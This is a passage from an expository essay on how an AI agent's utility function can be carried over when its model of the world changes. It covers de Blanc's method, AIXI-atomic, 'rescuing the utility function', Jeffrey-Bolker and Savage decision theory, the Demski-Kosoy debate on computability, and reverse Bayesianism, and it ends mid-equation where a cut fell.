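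Symmetry causes a different problem. Suppose an agent lives in a ring of four identical rooms, can move clockwise or anticlockwise, gets the same reading everywhere, and wants to be in room 1. Even if the new model is an exact copy of the old one, four maps fit perfectly, one for each rotation of the ring, and only one keeps the goal in room 1. The method is designed to ignore labels, so it can't identify that map, and the random starting point of the search determines which room gets the value. Averaging the four maps would make every room worth 0.25 and give the agent no reason to move. A distinctive reading in one room, such as a window, would identify the correct map, and most real environments have many such readings. But if the rooms differ only slightly, a slight difference in fit still determines which room gets all the value.

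The map can also lose a distinction that matters only to U. In the sealed vault example, the old model has one state for diamond inside, worth 1, and another for glass, worth 0. The two states give the same readings, and no action changes the contents. An agent that is short of memory might merge them into a single "sealed vault" state in its new model, because the distinction never improves a prediction. φ then has to divide the new state between the two old ones. If φ gives the diamond state probability p, the round trip from old to new and back adds −ln p − ln(1 − p) to the total for each action. This is smallest at p = 0.5, so every vault is worth 0.5, even if the agent was 99% sure that this one contained diamond.

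The total that φ minimises, like abstraction error, does not depend on U. Treating U as an extra sensor reading would ensure that states with different values never looked the same, but the new model would then have to specify that reading for each of its states, which is what the translation was supposed to work out.

Sometimes the new model contains nothing that the goal refers to. Pärnpuu discusses "warrantless goals", such as an instruction to find someone's sister when that person has no sister. φ has to match every new state to old ones, so the method always returns some utility function, even when the goal has lost its referent. A large total mismatch after fitting might serve as a warning, but the total covers the whole model, so a good fit elsewhere could hide a bad match for the one thing the goal is about.

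Readers made two further complaints in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, an early online discussion of the paper. One asked why the method uses Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives a different value if you swap P and Q. De Blanc specifies the order, treating each model's own matrices as the truth, but doesn't explain why this measure is the right one. Another reader thought it was premature to look for specific algorithms because changing ontologies involves so many hard philosophical problems.

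De Blanc calls the algorithm ad hoc, notes that it covers only one class of ontologies, and says that it is computationally intractable for large ones. The two maps in the corridor example have 40 entries in total, but two models with a hundred on–off variables each would have about 10³⁰ states apiece, so each map would have about 10⁶⁰ entries. De Blanc also leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors or motors change, or if its model is continuous.

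### An agent that never translates

Arbital's article on ontology identification describes AIXI-atomic, a diamond maximiser that can consider only hypotheses in which the world is made of classical atoms. It therefore interprets evidence of quantum physics as the output of a vast computer made of classical atoms. Its utility function is defined for every hypothesis it can consider, so it never has an ontological crisis in de Blanc's sense, but its goal is no longer about our diamonds.

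The article points out that AIXI-atomic behaves exactly like an agent that does believe in quantum universes but is indifferent to what happens in them. Suppose this other agent gives classical universes a tiny probability ε and gives every quantum universe the same utility, c. The expected utility of an action a is

$$(1 - \varepsilon)\,c + \varepsilon\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{classical atoms}, a]$$

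The first part is the same for every action, so only the second part affects the agent's choices, however small ε is. The agent has lost track of its goal, but instead of doing nothing, it will use up anything in our universe for a slight chance of more diamond in another universe that almost certainly doesn't exist.

Common sense suggests that an agent that learns nuclear physics should instead decide that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, and that covalent bonds are shared electrons. It should then go on counting diamonds. The article calls getting an agent to do this the utility rebinding problem. Borderline cases such as carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons, raise a separate question. According to the article, nobody had proposed even a candidate formula for rebinding. De Blanc's method is arguably a candidate, but only for small finite state models, and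 nobody could fit it to a model of physics. The agent could also ask its programmers what they meant by "carbon", but if its designers defined "programmer" in terms of classical atoms too, it may not be able to find anyone to ask.

### Rescuing the utility function

Yudkowsky proposes that when we translate a goal into a new model of the world, discoveries about what things consist of should not, by default, change what we value. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* compares this principle to the rule that a new scientific theory must still account for old observations. For example, astronomers who put the Sun at the centre of the solar system still had to explain why it appears to rise every morning.

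In the article's example, people want the world to be warm for its own sake, as most of us want our friends to be happy and not just to seem so. Scientists then show that heat is disordered kinetic energy, the random motion of particles. Picturing particles bouncing around, however fast, doesn't give these people a feeling of warmth. They might despair and conclude that there is no such thing as heat. Or they might decide that heat was made of parts all along, that warm water still has it, and that they should now value the motion of the particles as they used to value warmth. The article recommends the second reaction and calls it rescuing the utility function.

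It presents this as a norm because the scientific facts are compatible with either reaction. Physics shows that heat consists of moving particles. The despairing conclusion adds the value claim that only a basic, irreducible kind of heat is worth having.

Consistency doesn't settle the question either. A person who has erased every feeling about warmth and a person who values disordered kinetic energy both have consistent values and no wish to change them. Someone who has just learned the modern theory of heat and is still confused could become either, and no theorem about coherent preferences determines which. The article can therefore only appeal to the confused person's intuitions. It suggests that a utility function that is zero everywhere isn't an especially sensible way to resolve the confusion. It also suggests asking what one would have valued if one had grown up with that theory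 and nobody had suggested it was a reason to panic.

This appeal is persuasive for heat, but it requires confused intuitions. An artificial agent that computes U over classical atoms has no leftover intuitions about diamonds that might favor one resolution. Its designers do, so for such an agent the principle is useful as advice to them.

The norm and de Blanc's method complement each other well. The norm requires the agent to transfer value from heat to whatever heat consists of, but gives no procedure for finding it. De Blanc's method searches for a match, and a good fit is evidence that particle motion has the role in the new model that heat had in the old one. For example, a hot object melts ice in the old model, and in the new one its fast-moving particles break the bonds that hold the ice together. But a good fit can't show that the agent ought to value the match.

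Some cases need more than a direct transfer. Suppose people believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and came to think that this fluid made warmth good. When the theory failed, they could look for the closest thing to caloric that does exist, which Arbital suggests might be electricity. Arbital recommends going back to the original feeling about warmth instead and starting again from there. A map fitted to predictions would probably avoid electricity without any backtracking, because disordered motion is what melts the ice. But the map cannot distinguish an original feeling from a theory that people built on it, so it translates whatever U contains, including mistakes.

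This difference matters more for moral beliefs than for heat. Pärnpuu describes a devout Christian who loses her faith but still wants to help the poor, and now justifies doing so by an idea of the common good. Arbital discusses a similar case, in which someone thinks goodness means whatever God wants and then stops believing in God. This person could look for the nearest thing to a God, or return to the intuitions that the theory was meant to explain. The article favours returning to the intuitions here, because the theory rested on a false factual belief. It leaves open how many explicit moral theories deserve rescuing in general, and notes that several rules for deciding this would each be self-consistent.

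### Later formal work

Stuart Armstrong developed a more general formalism in *Generalised models*, a sequence of posts from 2020 and 2021. He describes a model by its features, the environments in which it applies, and the probabilities it assigns. A refinement is a better model in which each old environment corresponds to one or more new ones. For example, the ideal gas law treats all gases alike, while the van der Waals equations add a feature for the volume that a gas's own molecules take up. Ignoring that feature gives back the old description. If q is the map that does this and R is the old reward, a translated reward R* must satisfy R*(e) = R(q(e)) for every new environment e that the old model covers.

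This is the same composition as de Blanc's, but here the map comes with the discovery, so nobody has to search for it. The critic who raised the staircase problem had also argued for this approach, saying that evidence strong enough to change an agent's ontology usually indicates how the old and new terms correspond. Special relativity, for instance, came with rules for adding velocities that replaced the old ones. The argument works well for theories that scientists write down, but less well for an agent that learns a new internal encoding, which may not come with instructions for reading it.

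The formalism can also be used to detect an ambiguous translation. If every red object in the old environments was also a cube, a reward for red objects could turn into a reward for redness or a reward for cubes, and only the first would reward a red ball. Armstrong calls a reward splintered when several natural translations conflict, and proposes that the agent should then become more cautious or ask for guidance. De Blanc's hill climbing would return a single map with no sign of the ambiguity. However, Armstrong does not fully define "natural", and without some such restriction almost every refinement would count as splintering.

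*Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models*, by a category theorist, looked at how category theory might yield results about splintering. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023), a primer by Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, including Armstrong, widened the subject to any concept, feature or goal that an agent must extend safely from one context to a more general one. They argue that AI alignment requires the ability to do this.

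The recent work on causal abstraction is closer to de Blanc's mathematics. Schooltink and Zennaro's abstraction error also compares two routes to the same prediction, and their models may cover just part of a system, while de Blanc's must cover all of it. But they start with a specified correspondence between the models, and they don't translate a utility function. Armstrong's formalism does translate one, but takes the map as given. De Blanc searches for a map and uses it to translate a goal, though only on a toy scale.

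Other researchers have tried to do without translation. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) studies agents that do not directly perceive their reward. It cites de Blanc's problem and avoids it through its choice of reward functions, but the agent can learn to do well only under certain assumptions about the reward. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later theory, is also an attempt to state goals in a way that does not depend on the agent's ontology.

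## Valuing coarse descriptions directly

An agent has to translate its goal only if the goal assigns values to the states of a particular model. In the 1960s, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory in which agents assign values to propositions instead. An agent can value "there is a diamond in the vault" without having a value for any arrangement of atoms. If the goal is about the coarse description, an agent that never thinks about atoms isn't approximating a more detailed goal.

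### A value for every proposition

In Jeffrey's theory, agents believe and desire the same kind of thing. "It will rain" and "I buy the mine" are both propositions, and each has a probability and a desirability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the rule that connects them:

$$Des(p) = \sum_i P(p_i \mid p)\, Des(p_i)$$

Each pᵢ is one way for p to be true. No two can be true at once, and together they cover every way p can be true. The desirability of p is therefore the average desirability of the pᵢ, weighted by how likely each is if p is true.

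Suppose an agent knows that a vault contains a clear stone. It gives a probability of 0.8 to diamond, which it values at 10, and 0.2 to glass, which it values at 0. The description "the vault contains a clear stone" is therefore worth 8. The agent then splits the diamond case into diamonds with few flaws (probability 0.6, worth 11) and diamonds with many flaws (probability 0.2, worth 7). Diamond is still worth (0.6 × 11 + 0.2 × 7) ÷ 0.8, or 10, and the clear stone is still worth 0.6 × 11 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.2 × 0, or 8. The agent could also split the flawed stones by colour or size without changing either number.

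The numbers stay the same because the rule requires the values of the parts to average to the value of the whole. If the agent decided that a badly flawed diamond was worth only 3, diamond in general would have to be worth 9, unless the agent also raised its value for the better stones. Jeffrey's rule allows either change, so it doesn't determine how an agent should value a distinction the agent has never considered.

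The parts in Jeffrey's rule don't have to be final outcomes, since each is an uncertain prospect that the agent could split again. The theory therefore has no distinction between desirability and expected desirability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. This removes the gap between U and Û. The fixed-definition view treats the 8 as an estimate of the stone's true value, but in Jeffrey's theory 8 is what the proposition is worth to an agent with these beliefs.

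Such an agent can still be persuaded to switch from plan B to plan A if the geologist's warning about the lookalike stone is convincing enough. An agent that wants a high assay score for its own sake would not switch, because it values a high score equally whether it comes from real diamond or the lookalike. This suggests that a coarse description is the proper object of a goal if the agent values every way of making it true equally. "High assay score" meets this condition for the second agent, but "clear stone" does not meet it for the first.

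*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, which compares Jeffrey and Bolker's framework with its main rival, explains one of the axioms behind the rule. An agent that prefers diamond to glass must rank "diamond or glass" between them. The essay also notes that the framework has no most detailed level of description, because the agent can split any proposition further.

This is no easier for a bounded agent. The standard theorem applies only to an agent that can rank every proposition in an infinite collection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* points out that even such an agent's preferences do not determine a single probability function. Suppose we measure the values in the vault example from the current average of 8, so that diamond is worth +2 and glass −8. Another account of the same agent could give diamond a probability of 0.88 and a value of about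 +1.8, and glass a probability of 0.12 and a value of about −13.3. The average value is zero in both accounts, and if we adjust every other proposition in the same way, both imply the same preferences. An observer who sees only the agent's choices therefore can't fully separate its beliefs from its desires.

### Savage's small worlds

The main rival to Jeffrey's theory comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who assigns probabilities to states of the world and utilities to consequences. An act determines which consequence follows in each state. This raises the question of how detailed the consequences have to be. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Savage gives the example of Jones, who is choosing between a sedan, a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. The simplest analysis treats these as three definite enjoyments. But a convertible is worth more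 if Jones gets his long holiday somewhere warm, and he would regret buying either car if a family member fell ill and he needed the money.

Savage concludes that the consequences in everyday decisions are really uncertain prospects. He describes a "grand world", in which a person makes one decision about how to live, and "small worlds", which group the grand world's states into coarser ones. A small-world consequence, such as owning a convertible, is a grand-world act with its own uncertain results. Savage calls a small world a pseudo-microcosm if it satisfies his axioms, and a microcosm if its probabilities and utilities also agree with those of the grand world.

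He then proves something that he finds surprising. The utilities in a pseudo-microcosm are always right, in the sense that each consequence's utility equals its expected value in the grand world. The probabilities can be wrong. If g and h are two small-world consequences and h is better, the small world assigns an event B the probability

$$Q(B) = \frac{E(h-g \mid B)\, P(B)}{E(h-g)}$$

where P and E are the grand world's probability and expectation. Q inflates the probability of events in which the better prize is especially valuable.

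Suppose a warm year and a cold year are equally likely. The convertible is worth 30 to Jones in a warm year and 10 in a cold one, and having no car is worth 0. The convertible's value in the small world is 20, which is correct. A ticket that wins the convertible only in a warm year is worth 0.5 × 30, or 15, to Jones. Someone who thinks the convertible is always worth 20 can explain this value only by giving a warm year a probability of 0.75.

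This error does no harm while Jones chooses among tickets for the convertible, because Q and the coarse utilities together rank them correctly. But if he used the same probability elsewhere, he would, for example, pay too much for a ticket that wins a fixed sum of money in a warm year. The error would then also show in his preferences. He would rather bet on a warm year when the prize is the convertible, but would have no preference between the two years when the prize is money, and one of Savage's axioms rules out this combination.

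The probabilities agree if the average difference in value between prizes is the same whichever small-world event occurs. Savage thinks we can confidently assume this for a lottery, since the numbers on the tickets ordinarily don't affect how much someone would enjoy a car. He considers the danger of being misled by a false microcosm "remote", but admits he has no practical criterion for detecting one without taking the grand world too seriously.

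Jeffrey's rule avoids the distortion, because an agent can value "convertible in a warm year" at 30 and "convertible" at 20 while keeping the probability of a warm year at 0.5. Savage's axioms require a consequence to be equally good in every state, which pushes the modeller towards very specific consequences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, "I drink lemonade" has to become "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But Savage also requires preferences over every pairing of states and consequences, including an act that results in lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold.

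*A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2018) discusses a traveller whose flight may be cancelled. Savage's theory requires an act that results in "arrived by plane" in every state, including those where the flight is cancelled. Gaifman and Liu prove that two acts with constant but unequal results are enough, provided that the theory assigns utilities only to gambles with finitely many outcomes. This makes the required preferences less fanciful, but they keep Savage's assumption that the agent has unlimited powers of deduction.

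The philosopher James Joyce raised a related problem for causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they bring about. David Lewis's version uses the probabilities of dependency hypotheses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes as maximally specific propositions about how the things an agent cares about depend on its acts. Suppose a student values passing an exam at 10 and studying at -1. If she studies, her chance of passing rises from 0.2 to 0.9, so studying is worth 8 and not studying is worth 2. But if she applies Lewis's formula to the coarse possibilities "I pass" and "I fail", and gives each a probability of 0.5, she leaves out the effect of studying on her chances, so studying is worth 4 and not studying is worth 5.

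Lewis would say that she chose the wrong partition, but someone who can't formulate maximally specific hypotheses would find it hard to choose the right one. *Interventionist decision theory* (2017) reports that Joyce considers Lewis's theory inadequate because it does not apply to the small-world decisions people actually face. The paper proposes a variant that uses causal models to meet this objection. *Decision theory and partition dependence*, a question on an online forum, contrasts Lewis's theory with Joyce's, in which the result doesn't depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. Causal theorists can therefore have invariance under splitting too, without adopting Jeffrey's practice of valuing acts as news.

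But even an agent whose calculations give the same result under any partition may have left something out of its model. *Making decisions in large worlds* recalls two proverbs that Savage used to distinguish small worlds from large ones. In a small world you can always "look before you leap", but in a large world you can't cross some bridges until you come to them. The paper argues that rational decisions in large worlds require something beyond Bayesian decision theory.

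### Why utility might not be computable

Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, uses Jeffrey and Bolker's framework in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) to argue against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and a rational agent's preferences are a computable function U from worlds to numbers. U alone must then identify high-level things among low-level ones. If the world consists of quarks and the agent values beauty, U has to detect beauty in arrangements of quarks.

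Jeffrey and Bolker's framework doesn't require complete worlds. A world would be an event that describes everything, but the theory works even if every event can be described in more detail. It also treats tables and quarks alike, as things that the agent infers from experience. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function even approximately, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions. Readers disagreed about whether this matches ordinary experience. One said that deciding feels like judging how good and how likely an outcome is, then combining the two. Another found no such separation between beliefs and values.

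Demski's main technical argument concerns computability. Suppose an endless string of bits describes the world. A utility function U is computable if there is a program that reads the string and, for any margin of error, halts with a number within that margin of the true utility. The program can read only finitely many bits before it halts, so the remaining bits can't make much difference to U. A computable utility function must therefore be continuous, meaning that worlds whose strings start with enough of the same bits must have nearly the same utility.

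This rules out some simple goals. Suppose an agent can push a button on any day, and it gets 10 if it ever pushes the button and −10 if it never does. A program that computed this utility would have to halt on an endless string of zeros, one for each day without a push, and print something close to −10. If it halts after reading a thousand zeros, it would print the same number for a world in which the agent first pushes the button on day 1,001, though that world is worth 10.

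An agent can still have expectations about this goal and update them. Suppose it assigns probability 0.2 to never pushing the button, 0.4 to pushing it on day 1, 0.2 to day 2, 0.1 to day 3, and so on, halving each day. As days pass without a push, its expectations change as follows.

| Days without a push | Probability that it ever pushes | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 3.3 |
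| 2 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | −3.3 |
| 4 | 0.20 | −6.0 |

Calculating each row takes only simple arithmetic, although no program can compute the utility of every complete world. In practice the agent would push the button immediately, because a guaranteed 10 is better than any of these expectations. Demski concludes that an agent must be able to evaluate events and update those evaluations coherently, but doesn't need to compute the utility of a world.

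He would go further and replace the utility function with expectations like those of a logical inductor, which the agent can update in any way that nobody can easily exploit. He concedes that this does not prevent all procrastination. If an agent gains by delaying one more step, as in Mennen's example, it might believe for ever that it will eventually act. Its beliefs would be coherent, but it would get the worst outcome. The approach therefore allows goals that reductive utility excludes, but does not guarantee that an agent achieves them.

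### A button controlled by a random program

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, agrees with Demski that changes of ontology are a real problem, but she thinks Jeffrey and Bolker's framework offers at most a hint of a solution. A complete solution would specify the language in which the agent constructs its propositions and how it revises their desirability after an observation. It would also include theorems showing that such an agent does well. Demski expects logical induction to provide these things, but Kosoy does not think he has shown that it can.

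Jeffrey's rule leaves a serious gap for the diamond maximiser. If "diamond" is one of the agent's propositions, the rule ensures that the agent values diamond consistently, but it does not connect that proposition to anything in a new physics. The designers would still have to explain how the agent recognises diamond.

Kosoy also disputes that expectations are easy to compute when utilities are not. In her counterexample, someone chooses a program at random by flipping coins for its bits, and the button goes down on round n if the program halts after n steps. This process is easy to simulate for any number of rounds. But the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program halts, called Chaitin's constant (Ω), which no program can compute. With Demski's values, the expected utility is 10Ω − 10(1 − Ω), or 20Ω − 10.

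An agent could run more and more programs and count those that halt, which would give it a rising lower bound on Ω, but it would never know how far the bound was from Ω. Suppose someone offers to push the button now in exchange for a fee c. The agent should accept if 10 − c is greater than 20Ω − 10, but no program can answer this correctly for every fee. Demski's example worked because it used an especially simple set of probabilities. He could reply that the agent needs only expectations that nobody can easily exploit, not exact ones. Those expectations would let it decide, but wouldn't ensure that it decided correctly.

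Kosoy asks whether we need uncomputable utilities. She argues that discontinuous utility functions are poorly motivated, that an agent with one may have no best policy, and that researchers don't yet understand the computable case well enough to know which generalisations are useful. Demski replies that he wants to include every coherent preference to avoid excluding any that people have. If there is no best policy, he suggests looking for a limit on the agent's losses instead. For procrastination, he would rely on human judgment. If people look at what a system is doing and want it to push the button now, he would count its failure to push as a mistake.

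### Computing a utility from preferences

Economists had already studied the connection between computable choices and computable utilities, for example in Richter and Wong's *Computable preference and utility* (2000). Lopez-Wild's theorem in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* (2025) clarifies what Demski's position requires. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern originally proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles with known probabilities satisfy certain axioms, the agent acts as though it were maximising the expectation of some utility function. Their theorem does not ensure that a program can compute this function.

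Lopez-Wild adds a condition to the usual axioms. The agent's preferences must be continuous, and for any simple gamble, a program must be able to list everything the agent ranks strictly above that gamble and everything the agent ranks strictly below it, though the lists may never end. An agent that meets this condition and the axioms has a computable utility function.

The proof assigns a worse gamble a utility of 0 and a better one a utility of 1, then measures anything in between by comparing it with mixtures of the two. If the agent prefers a gamble to a mixture with a 60% chance of the better one, but likes it less than a mixture with a 70% chance, the gamble's utility is between 0.6 and 0.7. Further comparisons can narrow this range to any precision. The classical proof shows that some mixture would leave the agent exactly indifferent but does not give a way to find it. Lopez-Wild's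 version needs only strict preferences, which a program can eventually find on its lists.

The agent with the button does not meet this condition, because its preferences between worlds are discontinuous. Lopez-Wild also proves a partial converse. If the set of outcomes is computably compact, which roughly means that a program can find finitely many small regions that cover it, then a computable utility function gives preferences that meet the condition. The set of infinite bit strings is computably compact. So for the worlds in Demski's argument, an agent has a computable utility function exactly when a program can list its preferences over gambles in this way.

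An agent can therefore have Demski's uncomputable goal only if its preferences don't cover all gambles on complete worlds. It might be able to evaluate the event "I have not pushed the button by day 4" but not compare every pair of these gambles. This fits his view that agents evaluate events, and a bounded agent may well have such limited preferences.

Lopez-Wild does not know whether the converse of the theorem holds without compactness, or whether a similar theorem holds for Savage's theory, in which the probabilities also have to come from the agent's preferences. The theorem sets no limit on computing time. A utility function could be computable in this sense and still take longer than the age of the universe to evaluate, so a bounded agent may still have to approximate it.

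### Fixing the ontology in which the goal is defined

Kosoy proposes keeping the utility function but defining it in a fixed, coarse, macroscopic ontology. As the agent learns, it adds detail beneath that ontology. A diamond maximiser might begin with states such as "diamond in the vault" and "vault empty". It later learns that diamond consists of carbon and that carbon burns in oxygen, so it stops heating its diamonds in air. Learning chemistry has improved the agent's predictions, but its utility function still refers only to what is in the vault. The utility function doesn't need to be translated, because every new hypothesis is a more detailed account of the same coarse states.

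Demski worries that the agent would have Knightian uncertainty about everything beneath the coarse level, meaning it would have no probabilities for the microscopic possibilities. An agent that prepares for the worst might then treat every unusual experiment as a possible catastrophe. Kosoy replies that the agent starts with this uncertainty in its coarse belief but spreads its probabilities over more definite refinements of that belief. The coarse belief alone might allow the probability that a hot diamond survives to be anything. A refinement that includes chemistry could put it at 5%, and evidence could make the agent confident in that refinement.

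Demski and Kosoy also disagree about whether human values fit into a single ontology. Demski suggests that people may value beautiful things that nobody ever sees, and that it isn't clear what sort of object this value is about. He also imagines someone who sees the world partly as a classical economist and partly as a hippie. Reconciling the two sets of values would take philosophical work that might never be finished, so there may never be a final list of things for a utility function to refer to. Kosoy finds the beauty example ill-defined and asks for an example as clear as the diamond maximiser. She sees no reason why a theory of rational agents should reconcile economists with hippies. Human preferences are only partly coherent, and she would have an AI system learn how they change over time.

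Kosoy's proposal is the more complete one for an artificial agent with a well-defined goal, since it explains how the agent can learn new physics without revising its utility function. However, the designers must choose coarse states that remain usable. If they had treated heat as a fluid called caloric, the agent would have to reconcile modern physics with a category that nothing belongs to. And if the agent's coarse ontology puts diamond and the lookalike stone in one category, the agent will not care about the difference between them, however much it learns about the stone.

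In infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy also developed, the agent's utility depends instead on which computations the universe runs and on their results. In infra-Bayesian reasoning, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent judges a plan by its worst expected result within the set. This lets the agent use hypotheses that describe only part of a world too complex for it to model. The physicalist part describes the universe without giving the agent a special position in it, and is used to work out which computations the universe runs. If the agent changes its mind about physics, it may also change its mind about which computations are running, but not about how much they are worth.

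This seems best suited to goals about minds, if a mind is a kind of computation. A goal about diamond would be harder to state, because it would require specifying a computation that takes place wherever there is diamond and nowhere else. The utility function must also satisfy the monotonicity principle, under which running an additional computation can never make things worse. An agent could prefer that a simulated person be happy instead of suffering, but it could not prefer that a suffering person had never existed. Many people would reject this as an account of their own values, and there have been later attempts to remove the restriction from the theory. Kosoy acknowledges that it is the theory's main drawback, but argues that an agent can still change its ontology without giving up its utility function.

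## Whether an old goal settles questions raised by new distinctions

Most carbon atoms have six protons and six neutrons. A rarer form, carbon-14, has eight neutrons, which makes it heavier and radioactive, but it forms the same chemical bonds. Designers who had never heard of neutrons could give a diamond maximiser its goal without considering whether carbon-14 counts. Once the agent discovers neutrons, it could count every atom with six protons, or leave out those with eight neutrons. The two rules give almost exactly the same count for every diamond the designers had seen.

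Chimpanzees raise a similar question about the category "person". People formed this category around whole human minds, which turned out to have parts. Chimpanzees have some of these parts, such as empathy and the ability to plan, but they have smaller frontal cortices and no recursive language. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities also decides whether a chimpanzee counts as one. People could agree on every fact about chimpanzee brains and still disagree about whether chimpanzees are persons.

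A reading of a goal is faithful if it agrees with the old goal on every case that the old goal settled. On one view, a refinement can leave several faithful readings, so an instruction to keep the goal fixed doesn't determine which one to use. Rescuing the utility function doesn't help, because the agent would then value whatever diamond turned out to consist of, and there are two candidates for that. More computing doesn't help either, since the agent may already know everything about carbon-14.

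### What a word referred to before anyone knew

In the 1970s, the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that a word can refer to a definite kind of thing long before anyone knows what that thing is. In *Meaning and Reference* (1973), Putnam imagines a planet called Twin Earth, just like ours except that its rivers and seas contain a different liquid with a long chemical formula, XYZ for short. In 1750, nobody on either planet could have told XYZ from H₂O, but Putnam argues that "water" already referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. When speakers point at a glass and call its contents water, they mean whatever is the same liquid as that, and finding out which liquids are the same may take a long scientific investigation. A speaker from Earth who called XYZ water in 1750 would have been wrong, and later chemistry would have exposed the mistake without changing the word's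 meaning. Putnam borrows Kripke's term "rigid" for words like this, which refer to the same thing in every possible world where they refer to anything.

If this is right, designers could point at some diamonds and tell the agent to make more of the same substance. Later discoveries would show which substance the goal had referred to all along. This approach can conflict with a translation like de Blanc's, which matches states by what they predict. An agent from Earth whose old model could not distinguish the two liquids would probably match both to its old state "water", but on Putnam's account only H₂O should count as water. Putnam's account also implies that two agents with identical programs can have different goals, because each goal depends partly on the samples around the agent.

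However, nearly all the atoms in the designers' diamonds had six protons, and nearly all had about the same weight, so "the same substance" could mean the same element or the same isotope. Pointing at more of these diamonds would not settle which. Twin Earth avoids this difficulty because H₂O and XYZ are different substances by any chemical standard. For "person", the relevant relation could be belonging to the same species or having a similar mind, and biological facts can't determine which one we should care about.

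David Lewis reached a conclusion similar to Putnam's with a different argument. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, he argues that scientists don't always have a choice about whether to identify an old theory's terms with a new theory's. If an old term means "whatever plays this role", and the new theory implies that a particular thing plays it, the identification follows from the definition. An agent whose goal term is defined this way would only have to find out what plays the role. But if the role of carbon is to form four bonds and build hard, clear crystals, carbon-12 and carbon-14 both play it. Adding carbon-12's atomic weight to the role would exclude carbon-14. So the designers' definition settles the question only if it includes something that distinguishes the candidates.

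Hartry Field's *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) considers Isaac Newton's word "mass", which had two equally good candidates for its referent. Newton held that an object's mass is the same for every observer and that its momentum is its mass times its velocity. In special relativity, no single quantity meets both conditions. Proper mass is the same for every observer, while relativistic mass, which increases with speed, gives the momentum when multiplied by velocity. For an airliner, the two differ by less than one part in a trillion, so Newton had no reason to distinguish them. Field concludes that Newton's word partially denoted each. A sentence containing it is true if true on both readings, false if false on both, and otherwise neither.

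For a goal, this means the old attitudes rank two plans only when every faithful reading ranks them the same way. Suppose an agent wants as much mass as possible. It can choose between 10 kilograms at rest and an object with a proper mass of 9 kilograms moving at 60% of the speed of light, which has a relativistic mass of 11.25 kilograms. The old goal doesn't rank these options, because the first has more proper mass and the second has more relativistic mass. It does rank 10 kilograms at rest above 9 kilograms at rest, because both readings agree.

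Pärnpuu discusses a more radical possibility from the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who argues that when one universal theory replaces another, the new concepts may have no logical relation to the old ones, even if both theories describe the planets well. The agent might then have to give up the old concept. For mass, Field's account seems better, since the two later quantities each preserve a recognisable part of what Newton believed. Pärnpuu contrasts such cases with simpler ones in which a bridge law, a rule connecting terms in the two theories, makes translation straightforward. He places multiple realisability between them. For example, a human and a chimpanzee may both be in pain although different things are happening in their brains, so a goal of reducing pain must not refer to only one pattern of brain activity.

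### Beliefs and values when a category splits

Decision theorists have studied how an agent's probabilities should change when it becomes aware of new possibilities. Standard Bayesian theory has no rule for this, because it treats learning as ruling out possibilities the agent already had in mind. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2010) construct the agent's states from acts and their consequences. Each state specifies the consequence of every act, so two acts and two possible consequences give 2² = 4 states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are 3² = 9 states. If it discovers a third act instead, there are 2³ = 8, because each old state splits in two.

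Their rule, reverse Bayesianism, preserves the ratios between old probabilities. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, state it for any two basic propositions A and B that can't both be true:

$$\frac{P^{+}(A)}{P^{+}(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Here P gives the probabilities before awareness grows and P⁺ gives them afterwards, and A and B both start with positive probabilities.

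Suppose a sealed crate contains ten tonnes of stone. The agent gives a probability of 0.6 to diamond, 0.3 to quartz and 0.1 to glass. It values a crate of diamond at 10 and the others at 0, so the sealed crate has an expected value of 6. If the agent becomes aware of a fourth possible stone and gives it a probability of 0.2, the other probabilities shrink to 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08. If it learns about carbon-14 instead, the diamond category splits, but the probabilities of its parts must still add up to 0.6.

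| | Before the split | After the split | What determines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of diamond | 0.6 | 0.6 | The old probabilities, under reverse Bayesianism |
| Ratio of diamond to quartz | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | The old probabilities, under reverse Bayesianism |
| Probability of carbon-14 diamond | Not considered | Between 0 and 0.6 | New evidence or a further assumption |
| Value of a crate of carbon-14 diamond | Not considered | Between 0 and 10, if it counts fully, partly or not at all | Not the old goal |

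Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) point out in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* that the rule doesn't fully determine the new probabilities, and they propose a further assumption to narrow them down. New evidence could also narrow them down, for example if it made the probability of ordinary diamond 0.5 and that of carbon-14 diamond 0.1.

Evidence doesn't fix the values in the same way. The agent might keep valuing ordinary diamond at 10, because that is what it had in mind. Or it might keep the average value of diamond at 10, because that is how it valued the whole category. If v is the value of a crate of carbon-14 diamond, it can do both only if

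$$\frac{0.5 \times 10 + 0.1 \times v}{0.6} = 10$$

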